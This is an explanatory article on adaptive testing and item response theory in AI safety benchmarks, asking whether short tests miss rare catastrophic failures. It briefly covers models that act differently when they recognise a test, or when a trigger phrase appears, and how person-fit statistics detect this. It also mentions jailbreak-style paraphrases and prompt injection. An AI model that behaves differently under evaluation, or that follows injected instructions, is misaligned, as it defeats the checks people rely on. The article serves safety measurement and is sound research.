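# Rare catastrophic failures and informative test items in AI safety testing

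## What is an informative test item, and what is a rare catastrophic failure?

AI safety testing means giving an AI model questions or scenarios and judging whether its responses are safe. Much of it concerns language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tester assembles a set of items, each a question or scenario with a rule for marking the response safe or unsafe. A published set of items is called a benchmark. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, marks each response. Developers consult the results when deciding whether to release a model, and outsiders use them to compare models from different companies.

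Full benchmarks are expensive to run, and many of their items provide little information because nearly every model passes them. Statisticians can measure how informative an item is, and tests built on that measure can be far shorter. But a model that fails once in a million attempts also passes nearly every time, and some failures this rare would do enormous harm.

### Informative items

The measure comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict each response from a trait of the test-taker and properties of the item. It grew up around human examinations. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, with the models as test-takers, the prompts as items and safe responses as the correct answers. They used the two-parameter version:

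P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, which on a safety benchmark means its general tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a safe response is as likely as an unsafe one. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates models around that point. The probability of a safe response rises with θ along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve crosses one half at b and is steeper when a is larger.

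Suppose an easy item directly asks for instructions to build a bomb, and a hard item hides the same request in a long piece of fiction. Both items have a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are −3 for the easy item and 1 for the hard one (the numbers are invented). A model of ability 0 responds safely to the easy item with probability 0.95 and to the hard item with probability 0.27. For a model of ability 2, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.73. The hard item therefore distinguishes between the two models much better than the easy item, on which they perform almost equally well.

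"Safe" here means whatever response earns credit on the benchmark. On a benchmark of harmful requests, that is generally a refusal, whereas on OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests only look harmful, it is an answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively, at −0.67 to −0.77, with ability on two benchmarks of harmful requests, so a high θ on one benchmark doesn't show that a model is safe in general. The item parameters also depend on the models that supplied the data, as Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) stress in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. If every one of those models passes an item, the estimate of its difficulty, b, diverges towards minus infinity.

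Fisher information is how much one response is expected to sharpen the estimate of a stated parameter. For ability, in the two-parameter model, it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a safe response. The formula takes only a few steps to derive. If the response is safe, a small increase in θ raises the logarithm of its probability at the rate a(1 − P); if the response is unsafe, the rate is −aP. Fisher information is the average of the squared rate, which is P × a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) × a²P², and that simplifies to a²P(1 − P).

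The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) explains that information is highest where the outcome is most uncertain and approaches zero where it is nearly certain. If a tester is 99 percent confident that a response will be safe, a safe response barely changes the estimate. An unsafe response would change it a lot, but is expected only once in a hundred tries. Because the formula averages over both outcomes, the item carries little information, and almost all of it comes from the rare unsafe response.

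For a model of ability 1, the hard item above provides information of 0.25 and the easy one about 0.018. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Reducing that error to 0.5 takes 16 items like the hard one or about 226 like the easy one. Adaptive testing therefore selects each item based on the responses so far, usually taking the one that provides the most information about ability.

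An item's information is always relative to a chosen parameter. An item that adds little to the estimate of ability, θ, may add more to the estimate of something else, such as how often a model complies with one particular kind of request.

### Rare catastrophic failures

Testers need to define a failure before they can count it. Engineers who test aircraft and cars often have a precise definition. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. For language models, the definition is usually a threshold on a grader's score. In the main experiments of *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a response counted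 as harmful when a grading model scored it at 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

The failure probability is the chance of a failure on one draw from a reference distribution, meaning a stated population of inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write it as

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

where D is the reference distribution, M(x) is the model's output on the input x, and C equals 1 when that output has the property of interest. The choice of D can change the answer completely. A model that almost never fails on schoolchildren's homework questions may fail often on prompts from people trying to break it. Wu and Hilton worked with artificial distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters, which they could specify exactly. Nobody can do the same for the prompts that the public will send next month. They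 also point out that inputs which are very rare under one distribution can become much more common when the distribution shifts, above all when an adversary does the choosing.

Their experiments made the model deterministic, so only the inputs were random. In ordinary use, a language model often samples its response at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. The per-prompt failure probability is a second quantity, the chance that a sampled response to one fixed prompt is a failure. Angell and colleagues call it query risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it elicitation probability.

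The probability that a model fails on a given request is often small but not zero. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. When they took a single response per request, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, the model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The probability also depends on the exact wording. For one request, about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the same model's failure probability at roughly one in eight million. A paraphrase with no adversarial intent raised the estimate to 28 percent.

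The failure probability is the average of the per-prompt failure probability over the reference distribution. Two models can both have a failure probability of one in a million and still fail in very different ways. One might fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while the other fails once in a million tries on every prompt. Only the first has a prompt that somebody could discover, share and use to make it fail at will.

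Such small probabilities matter because of exposure, the number of times a system is used. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, for an expected count of one harmful output a day. If the uses are independent, about 37 percent of days will still pass without a failure. Over a week, the expected count is seven, and the chance of no failures falls below one in a thousand. At a billion queries a day, the expected count is a thousand a day. A footnote in their paper equates the expected count with the chance of at least one failure, but this is a fair approximation only when the count is well below one. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts. At the same one-in-a-million failure rate, a tester who runs a thousand prompts once each will most likely see no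 failures.

Severity is how much harm a failure does. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act, lists death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure among "serious incidents." A catastrophic failure is at least that severe, so even one matters. Safety benchmarks often don't record severity. Spagliardi and colleagues reduced graded judgments of severity to safe or unsafe before fitting their model, and they list the lost information as a limitation. The parameters a and b also don't measure how often people send a prompt.

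Multiplying the three quantities gives the expected loss:

expected loss = exposure × failure probability × severity

This is the usual engineering notion of risk. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page, it is the probability of an event per year times the damage, in euros per year. Where a model can fail in several ways, the expected losses add up. Three invented failures of a model with a million uses a day show both what the product captures and what it leaves out:

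| Failure | Probability per use | Expected frequency | Loss each time | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting reply | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day | €10 | €10,000 |
| Payment sent to the wrong account | 1 in 1 million | 1 a day | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Industrial accident | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 days | €10 million | €10,000 |

The last column gives weight to the accident, which a count of failures would almost ignore. But it also treats the accident as equivalent to a thousand insults a day, which few people would accept. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to "probability times consequence" for this reason. They preferred to state separately what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it happens. From these they drew a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level. They held that the risk is the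 whole curve, and that the expected loss is only its mean.

### Four questions for a safety test

A tester may want to know which of several models is safer, how often one model fails, whether it can fail in a particular way, or how bad its worst case is. Whether a test made of informative items neglects catastrophic failures depends on which of these questions the tester is asking.

To decide which of several models is safer, a tester only needs to measure how they differ. Balkır and colleagues design their test for this purpose and stop testing a pair of models once the order is clear. An item that every model passes with the same near-certainty doesn't help rank them, even if all of them would eventually fail it. The ranking can also depend on how many responses the tester samples. In an experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 percent of the requests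 harmfully when sampled once per request. After 10,000 samples per request, the figures were 74.0 percent for the Llama model and 63.9 percent for the Qwen model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that reproducing a benchmark's scores with a short test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

A ranking of models does not show how often each one fails. The safest of ten models may still fail too often for use in a hospital. Determining how often a model fails requires a reference distribution and an estimate of the failure probability under it. Corso and colleagues regard this estimate as important for acceptance and certification. When the probability is very small, estimating it by ordinary sampling takes a great many draws.

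A single example, however improbable, proves that a model can fail in a given way. Corso and colleagues call the search for such examples falsification. An unsuccessful search only adds some confidence that the model cannot fail that way. Proving that it cannot requires formal verification, a mathematical argument that covers every possible input, which is difficult to scale to large systems. Kaplan and Garrick proposed putting the kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for into a category called "other" and assigning it a probability like the rest.

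"Worst case" has more than one meaning. For Kaplan and Garrick, it would be the far end of the risk curve, the greatest damage possible. Jones and colleagues define worst-query risk as the highest per-prompt failure probability among the prompts in a deployment, which measures likelihood but not severity. The "most-likely failure" in Corso and colleagues is the failure-causing input that is most probable under the reference distribution. For a chatbot, that input might produce a clumsy insult, while the most damaging thing the same model could produce is a working recipe for a nerve agent.

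## How does adaptive testing choose items, and what has it done on safety benchmarks?

Two research groups tried adaptive testing on safety benchmarks in 2026. On some benchmarks, a few dozen adaptively chosen items or fewer ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full set. On others, randomly drawn items did just as well as adaptively chosen ones.

### The loop

Before testing a new model, the tester estimates a and b for every item by running the whole benchmark on many other models and fitting the two-parameter model to their responses. This step, called calibration, produces a bank of items whose parameters stay fixed from then on.

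The tester knows nothing yet about the new model's ability, so starts from a prior, an assumption about which values of θ are likely. The usual choice is the standard normal prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes 0 the first estimate. Spagliardi and colleagues then compute the information of every unused item at the current estimate, give the model the item with the most, mark the response, and update the estimate. They repeat these steps for a fixed number of items, while other designs stop once the standard error of θ falls below a chosen level.

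For the update, they take the most probable value of θ given the prior and all the responses so far. With a standard normal prior, that value solves

θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ))

The sum runs over the items used so far, xⱼ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and Pⱼ(θ) is the predicted probability of a safe response. Each term is the gap between the response and the prediction, multiplied by the item's discrimination. The θ on the left comes from the prior, which pulls the estimate towards 0. Without the prior, the estimate after a single safe response would be infinite, because a higher θ always makes a safe response more likely.

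An invented pool of five items illustrates the loop. All five have a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are −4, −1, 0, 2 and 3. At θ = 0, the item at 0 has information of 0.25, the maximum for this discrimination. The items at −1, 2, 3 and −4 have 0.197, 0.105, 0.045 and about 0.018 respectively, so the item at 0 comes first. If the response is safe, the equation becomes θ = 1 − P(θ). Its solution is about 0.40, since P(0.40) is about 0.60.

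After a safe response one would expect a harder item, but this pool has nothing between 0 and 2. The item at −1 lies 1.4 below the new estimate and the item at 2 lies 1.6 above it. Their information is 0.159 and 0.140, so the item at −1 comes next. Discrimination could have reversed that order: with a = 1.5, the item at 2 would carry 0.172. Here is one way the whole run might go:

| Step | Difficulty of item chosen | Information | Response | New θ | Standard error |
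|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | safe | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.159 | safe | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.153 | unsafe | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.065 | unsafe | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.012 | safe | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The item at −4 comes last, and the safe response to it moves the estimate by less than 0.01. A test limited to four items would have left it out.

The standard errors in the table include the prior as one unit of information, so the items must supply 3 more units to reduce the error to 0.5. That takes at least 12 items with a discrimination of 1, but only three with a discrimination of 2 if their difficulties match the model's ability exactly, because information at the matching point grows with the square of discrimination. Very short tests are therefore possible when a benchmark contains a few highly discriminating items.

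The share of safe responses in an adaptive test means little by itself. The rule favours items that the model passes about half the time, so with a large enough pool, a very safe model and a mediocre one could both pass about half of their items. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) likewise notes that informative items are not representative and that the raw pass rate on them need not match the full-benchmark rate. Testers therefore report θ or use it to predict the full score.

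### From military recruits to language models

Psychologists developed adaptive testing to test people. Frederic Lord published a theory of "tailored testing" in 1970. *Psychometrics Behind Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Chang, 2013) surveys the statistical theory and the problems that emerged from large-scale use. The US Department of Defense began work on an adaptive version of its aptitude test for recruits in 1979 and introduced it at all its entrance processing stations in 1996–97. According to Official ASVAB, the test's website, it was the first large-scale adaptive test battery in a high-stakes setting.

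Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) ran the first large trial of adaptive testing on language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six general benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, on the published results of 102 models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. One measure of success was how closely a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 10 items per benchmark, the prediction was off by an average of 10.1 places when the items were chosen adaptively and 20.0 places when they were chosen at random. With 500 items, the averages were 8.3 and 9.1.

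Hofmann and colleagues also separated the effects of IRT scoring and adaptive selection. Ten random items scored with IRT were off by 14.1 places, so the scoring accounted for more than half of the improvement. Adaptive selection did more to reduce fluctuation between successive points in training. At 100 items, their index of this fluctuation was 19.8 for random items, 17.8 for random items with IRT scoring, and 6.1 for the full method.

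Adaptive selection also avoided items with label errors. In a 100-item test on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, random selection included an average of 0.75 such items, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection. A wrong answer key tends to give an item low discrimination, because good models are marked wrong about as often as poor ones, so the information formula ranks the item near the bottom.

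They ended a test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which for one model took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, also stop at a set precision, after a minimum of 30 items. They calibrated on more than 3,000 models. They choose each item at random from the five most informative to avoid overusing one type of question. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 41 items from a bank of 5,600 gave ability estimates close to those from the whole bank.

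Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, is less informative about models stronger than all those used to calibrate it. Items that none of the calibration models answered correctly all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. The test soon gives these items to a stronger model, but the fitted parameters don't show which of them are harder. The remedy is to recalibrate regularly with newer models.

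### Ranking models with a few safety items

Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to safety but changed the measure of success. They argue that predicting one safety benchmark from another makes little sense, because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm rather than a single competence. They instead checked whether a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of models. Their measure, which they call agreement, is the Spearman correlation between the models' estimated abilities on the short test and their safety scores on the full benchmark. A model's safety score is the share of items it handles safely. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. A short test with perfect agreement still misses any kind of failure that the full benchmark misses.

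For each of six benchmarks, they set aside ten models at random, calibrated on the rest, and compared the rankings of the ten. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 such splits. An agreement of 0.90 is high but leaves room for mistakes. If first and second place swapped in a ranking of ten, third and fourth swapped, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. The table gives the smallest number of adaptive items at which they found an agreement of 0.90, and the agreement for the same number of random items scored by simple averaging.

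| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

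The most striking result is on AIR-Bench 2024, a set of adversarial prompts covering 314 categories of risk, where six items, about 0.1 percent of the benchmark, gave an agreement of 0.91. The gain came from choosing the items. IRT scoring alone added almost nothing, since six random items scored that way reached only 0.74. The advantage had nearly disappeared by 38 items, when the adaptive test reached 0.94 and random selection 0.93. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating items, so the adaptive procedure uses them up quickly and a larger random draw includes some of them by chance.

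On Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile conversations written by people, 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated abilities (θ) ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues count this spread as extra resolution among the safest models. Some of it comes from the shape of the curve relating ability to score, which flattens near 1, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in θ. The spread and order of the safest models also depend on only a handful of failures. Spagliardi and colleagues give the example of scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which on 1,000 items means 43 unsafe responses versus one.

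An adaptive test gives each model different items, which is awkward for a public leaderboard, so Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed lists that any model can take. Their best IRT method builds a list one item at a time, each time adding the item that most reduces the sum of the standard errors across the calibration models. With six items on AIR-Bench, it reached an agreement of 0.88, a little below the adaptive test. A simpler method ranks items by total information without accounting for what the list already covers. With 51 items on Anthropic Red Team, it reached only 0.68, well below random selection.

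### Three abilities rather than one

The loop tracks a single θ, so it matters whether safety is a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with their eight benchmarks, which hold 5,255 items on harmful requests, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and truthfulness. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete data. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between abilities on different benchmarks.

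One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They settled on three:

- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, lie at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering, lies at the other.
- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer make up this factor, which is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).
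- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench and Health-ORSC make up this factor, which has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

It is less certain that there are three factors than that there is more than one. Some of their statistical criteria favoured two, and they treat "at least two" as the robust finding. They named the factors themselves, based on which benchmarks cluster together. Even so, a test that measures only one ability can't describe a model that refuses strictly and also states falsehoods. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, similarly lists Fluid Benchmarking's single ability axis as a weakness because it can miss behaviour specific to one skill.

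Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore ran adaptive tests separately on each benchmark. They judged the tests mainly by how accurately they predicted a model's full-benchmark score, and secondarily by how well they ranked the models. They calibrated on 75 percent of the models, tested on the remaining 25 percent, and repeated this for 20 random splits. They used a curve fitted to the calibration models to convert each short-test result into a predicted full score. They converted results from random sets of items the same way, so any difference between the adaptive and random tests came from the choice of items.

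About ten adaptively chosen items predicted the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. They also recovered the rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The adaptive test uses 97 to 99 percent fewer items than the full benchmarks, which include 296 items in HarmBench and 1,318 in OR-Bench-Hard. Ten random items shorten the test by the same amount, so the advantage of adaptive selection is its lower error.

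The advantage lasted longer when they predicted an average over all eight benchmarks. At 25 items, adaptive selection had 22 percent less error than random selection, which needed about 55 items to match it. Before averaging, they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all eight benchmarks were scored in the same direction. With 25 random items, that reversal alone raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any of their item-selection methods gave over random sampling.

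### Where random items do as well

In the experiments by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, adaptive selection's advantage on single benchmarks shrank as the tests got longer. At 25 items, its lead on the three benchmarks above had fallen to between 4 and 21 percent. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection at predicting scores on five of the eight benchmarks.

This is partly because the target is the full-benchmark score, a plain average over all the items. A random sample estimates that average directly, whatever mixture of traits the items measure, and its error shrinks steadily as the sample grows. An adaptive test estimates θ and then converts it to a score, so any misfit between the IRT model and the benchmark remains as error in the estimated score.

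Spagliardi and colleagues found two benchmarks where random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection at the size they tested for the 0.90 threshold. On HarmBench, 17 random items slightly outperformed 17 adaptive ones. They suggest that the benchmark is easy to compress because the models differ little on it. The result on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, is harder to explain. With 19 items, IRT-based selection had an agreement of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random selection. But random selection reached 0.90 at about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

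They don't explain the SafetyBench result, but poor calibration is a plausible reason. With ten of the 29 models set aside, only 19 remained to fit two parameters for each of 11,435 items. In such a small sample, some items will seem highly discriminating by chance, and a rule that picks the most discriminating items will pick those. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect on their own benchmarks by splitting their models in half and calibrating on each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 percent of it in the other half on AdvBench, and 38 percent on HarmBench. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent. Poor calibration can't be the full explanation, though, because Spagliardi and colleagues also used priors, and adaptive selection kept a small lead on the WMDP biology questions, which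 were also calibrated on 19 models.

Random selection has also been hard to beat outside safety testing. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared ways of choosing fixed subsets of items on 70 benchmarks. On the text benchmarks, estimating a model's score from a random tenth of the items gave an average error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 for two established selection methods. Their own method drew many random subsets, kept the one that best reproduced a few cheap models' results on a larger pool, and reduced the error to 2.7 points.

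A weakness of random selection is that a few draws give very inaccurate scores. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so a draw that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. Ling and colleagues show that evaluating more models doesn't average this error away. An error shared by every model distorts their ranking less than their scores.

Much of a short test's accuracy may come from the statistical method that predicts the full score from the responses, after the items are chosen. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, greatly improved existing methods by changing only this step. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that random items combined with regression beat most variants of IRT-based selection, which got worse when the new models were better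 than the old ones. This weakness matters because developers mostly want to test new models.

Adaptive testing also requires calibration first, which means running the full benchmark on every calibration model. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend IRT for benchmarks that testers will reuse, or where each response is expensive to obtain or grade. For a one-off evaluation or a small benchmark, they advise running every item. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that a calibrated item bank may not exist for a new benchmark, or for safety-critical tasks that require comprehensive coverage.

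## Does choosing informative items discard the rare failures?

An adaptive test skips the items that a model seems almost certain to handle safely, so it misses any defect that only those items would reveal. Running the full benchmark would catch such a defect if it appears reliably on particular items that other models pass. But the full benchmark does little better than the adaptive test when a failure is rare on every item, or when no item in the benchmark would provoke it.

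### The arithmetic near certainty

For an item with a discrimination of 1, the information about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe response. At P = 0.5, this is 0.25. At P = 0.999, where the model fails once in 1,000 tries, it is 0.000999, or about 1/250 as much. If the model fails once in a million tries, the item gives about 1/250,000 as much information as it does at P = 0.5.

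A higher discrimination can make up some of the difference, because information grows with the square of discrimination. But an item at P = 0.999 would need a discrimination of nearly 16 to match an even-odds item with a discrimination of 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations vary by roughly a factor of ten within each of their benchmarks, which corresponds to a factor of about 100 in information. As long as the bank holds ordinary items near the model's ability, the near-certain items will rank last.

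The value is low because a failure is unlikely, even though a failure would be very informative. With a discrimination of 1, the log-probability of an unsafe response at P = 0.999 changes at a rate of −0.999, which squares to almost 1. For either response to an even-odds item, the squared rate is 0.25. A failure therefore counts about four times as much as a response to the even-odds item. Multiplying that by the failure's one-in-1,000 chance gives the 1/250 above.

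Even then, the ability estimate doesn't move far. Suppose the responses so far have reduced the standard error of θ to 0.5. A failure on the near-certain item, such as answering a plain request for bomb-making instructions that nearly every other model refuses, lowers the estimate by about 0.25. A failure on an even-odds item lowers it by about 0.12. Under the two-parameter model, if both items have the same discrimination, the more surprising failure can't count for much more than twice the ordinary one, because the rate of change never exceeds the discrimination.

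Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to detect unexpected patterns of responses. A person-fit statistic compares a test-taker's responses with those that the IRT model predicts at the estimated ability. It flags test-takers who fail easy items while passing hard ones, which can indicate cheating or carelessness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. They told models to be as cautious as possible, but only on one category of HarmBench items or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The statistic flagged 80 to 100 percent of these runs, at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. But it can only use collected responses, so it can't reveal a failure on an easy item that an adaptive test skipped.

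### Information about what?

The figure of 1/250 applies to information about ability. Suppose the tester instead wants to know p, the probability that the model fails one particular item, so that p = 1 − P. The tester can express p directly, as its logarithm, or as log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)). The information in one response depends on which of these the tester wants to estimate:

| Failure probability p | About the log-odds: p(1 − p) | About p: 1/(p(1 − p)) | About log p: p/(1 − p) |
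|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 0.000001 | about 1 million | about 0.000001 |

The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column. Information about p is converted to another scale by multiplying it by the square of the rate at which p changes along that scale. As the log-odds increase, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the information becomes p²(1 − p)² divided by p(1 − p), which is p(1 − p). As log p increases, p changes at the rate p, and the same calculation gives p/(1 − p).

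In IRT's two-parameter model, the log-odds of a safe response are a(θ − b), so an item's information about ability is a² times the value in the first of the three information columns. Ranking the items by their information about p itself reverses the order. A response to the once-in-1,000 item gives about 250 times as much information about that item's p as a response to the even-odds item gives about its own.

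This means only that a probability near zero is easy to estimate in absolute terms, which doesn't justify using near-certain items. After 1,000 responses, the standard error is about 0.016 for the even-odds item and 0.001 for the rare one, but the second error is as large as the probability itself. The tester still couldn't reliably distinguish one failure in 1,000 from one in a million. At a million uses a day, that is the difference between 1,000 failures a day and one.

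When ratios matter, the relevant scale is log p, and a single response to a near-certain item again provides very little information on that scale. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states the practical consequence, which is that the number of graded responses needed for a fixed relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. A single response to a near-certain item measures a rare failure poorly whether or not an adaptive test chose the item.

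Skipping an item is harmless when the aim is to measure ability (θ), because many other items provide evidence about it. It is riskier when the aim is to estimate that item's own failure probability, because responses to other items help only through the fitted curve.

If the curve is right, well-matched items help a great deal in estimating the probability p of a rare failure. When ability θ is far above an item's difficulty b, log p is approximately −a(θ − b), where a is the item's discrimination. If a is 1 and b is known, a standard error of 0.5 in θ therefore puts p within a factor of about 1.65 either way. A dozen well-matched items can achieve that precision, whereas repeating the near-certain item would take about 4,000 responses.

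This shortcut is an extrapolation, because the tester observes the middle of the curve and reads a probability off its far end. Spagliardi and colleagues checked their fitted curves by comparing the predicted and observed share of models that handled each item safely. The typical discrepancy ranged from 0.008 on Anthropic Red Team to 0.038 on the WMDP biology questions. Those fits are good enough for ranking models, but even 0.008 is eight times a failure probability of one in 1,000. They note that the check used the same data as the fitting, so it did not test new predictions. With 77 models, the smallest nonzero failure rate observable on any item is 1.3 percent.

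A small error in the curve could make the extrapolation very wrong. Suppose that every model, however safe, has an extra one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any item. Where the original curve predicts a 0.5 probability of a safe response, the true probability would be 0.4995, and it would take about a million responses to bring the standard error down to that difference. Where the original curve predicts one failure in a million, the true rate would be about one in 1,000.

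Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit a four-parameter model, which allows for slips of this kind, and it never outperformed the two-parameter model. But this is weak evidence about such rare slips. They had about 170 models per benchmark and one response from each model to each item, so a slip rate of one in 1,000 on an item would produce an average of only 0.17 failures across all the models. On several benchmarks, the fitting procedure for the four-parameter model also failed to find the best parameter values. They collected the responses at zero temperature, where a model chooses its most likely next piece of text, so we can infer little from the data about what the same model would do on its thousandth try.

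### How failures drop out of the test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items before the adaptive test began, leaving 5,067. The removed items include unanswered ones and ones that every model passed or every model failed. They dropped the unanimous items because these carry no information about differences between the models in the study. Which items are unanimous depends on the models. When they restricted one analysis to 134 models with complete data, 12 more items became unanimous.

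Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less before building their fixed lists. If a share f of the models passes an item, the variance is f(1 − f). With their 29 to 82 models, a single failure raises the variance above the threshold, so the rule removes only items that every model passed or every model failed. With more models, the same threshold would also remove items that a few models failed. It would remove an item that one of 192 models failed, or one that 30 of 3,000 failed.

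Removing items on which every model got the same result makes sense for comparing the models already tested. But for a new model, a failure may be most alarming on a request that every earlier model refused. If the developer has accidentally damaged the model's training to refuse some kind of request, the remaining items may not reveal it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* suggests publishing recalibrated versions of established benchmarks without their "overly easy" items, among others. That would lower costs and separate strong models better, but anyone who used only the new version would also lose the easy items as a check on new models.

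Easy items that remain after the cleaning come last in the selection order, so a test that stops after a few dozen items never includes them.

A short test also covers few subjects. The six items that ranked models well on AIR-Bench 2024 can cover at most six of its 314 risk categories, if each item belongs to one category. The full benchmark has about 18 items per category. If a model fails every item in one category and behaves well in all the others, six randomly chosen items would include one of those failures only about 2 percent of the time. Adaptive selection could do better or worse, depending on whether that category contains highly discriminating items. But since every adaptive test starts from the same ability estimate and follows the same rule, similar models get similar items, and some categories might never come up for any of them.

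The full benchmark's overall score would hardly reveal this defect either, since 18 failures out of 5,694 items lower it by 0.3 percentage points. But after a full run, the tester has the 18 responses and can look at the results by category. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), which proposes a method for shortening benchmarks, warns in its ethics statement that aggressive pruning may omit rare but important capabilities, and that this is particularly consequential for safety-critical evaluation.

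The test can also miss a defect that is common among models if the defect is unrelated to θ. If models with high ability fail an item about as often as models with low ability, the item's fitted discrimination will be close to zero, and it will carry almost no information at any ability. Hofmann and colleagues' method avoids items with wrong answer keys in the same way, which is one of its advantages. But the pass and fail records alone don't show whether an item has a faulty key or measures a separate weakness, and the selection rule skips both.

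The same applies when safer models fail an item more often than less safe ones. This could happen with a request that only the most capable models can carry out, if those models also refuse other requests more reliably. Spagliardi and colleagues allow only positive values for discrimination, so their version of the model can at best give such an item a value near zero. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, and give the example of a model that resists direct harmful requests but is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

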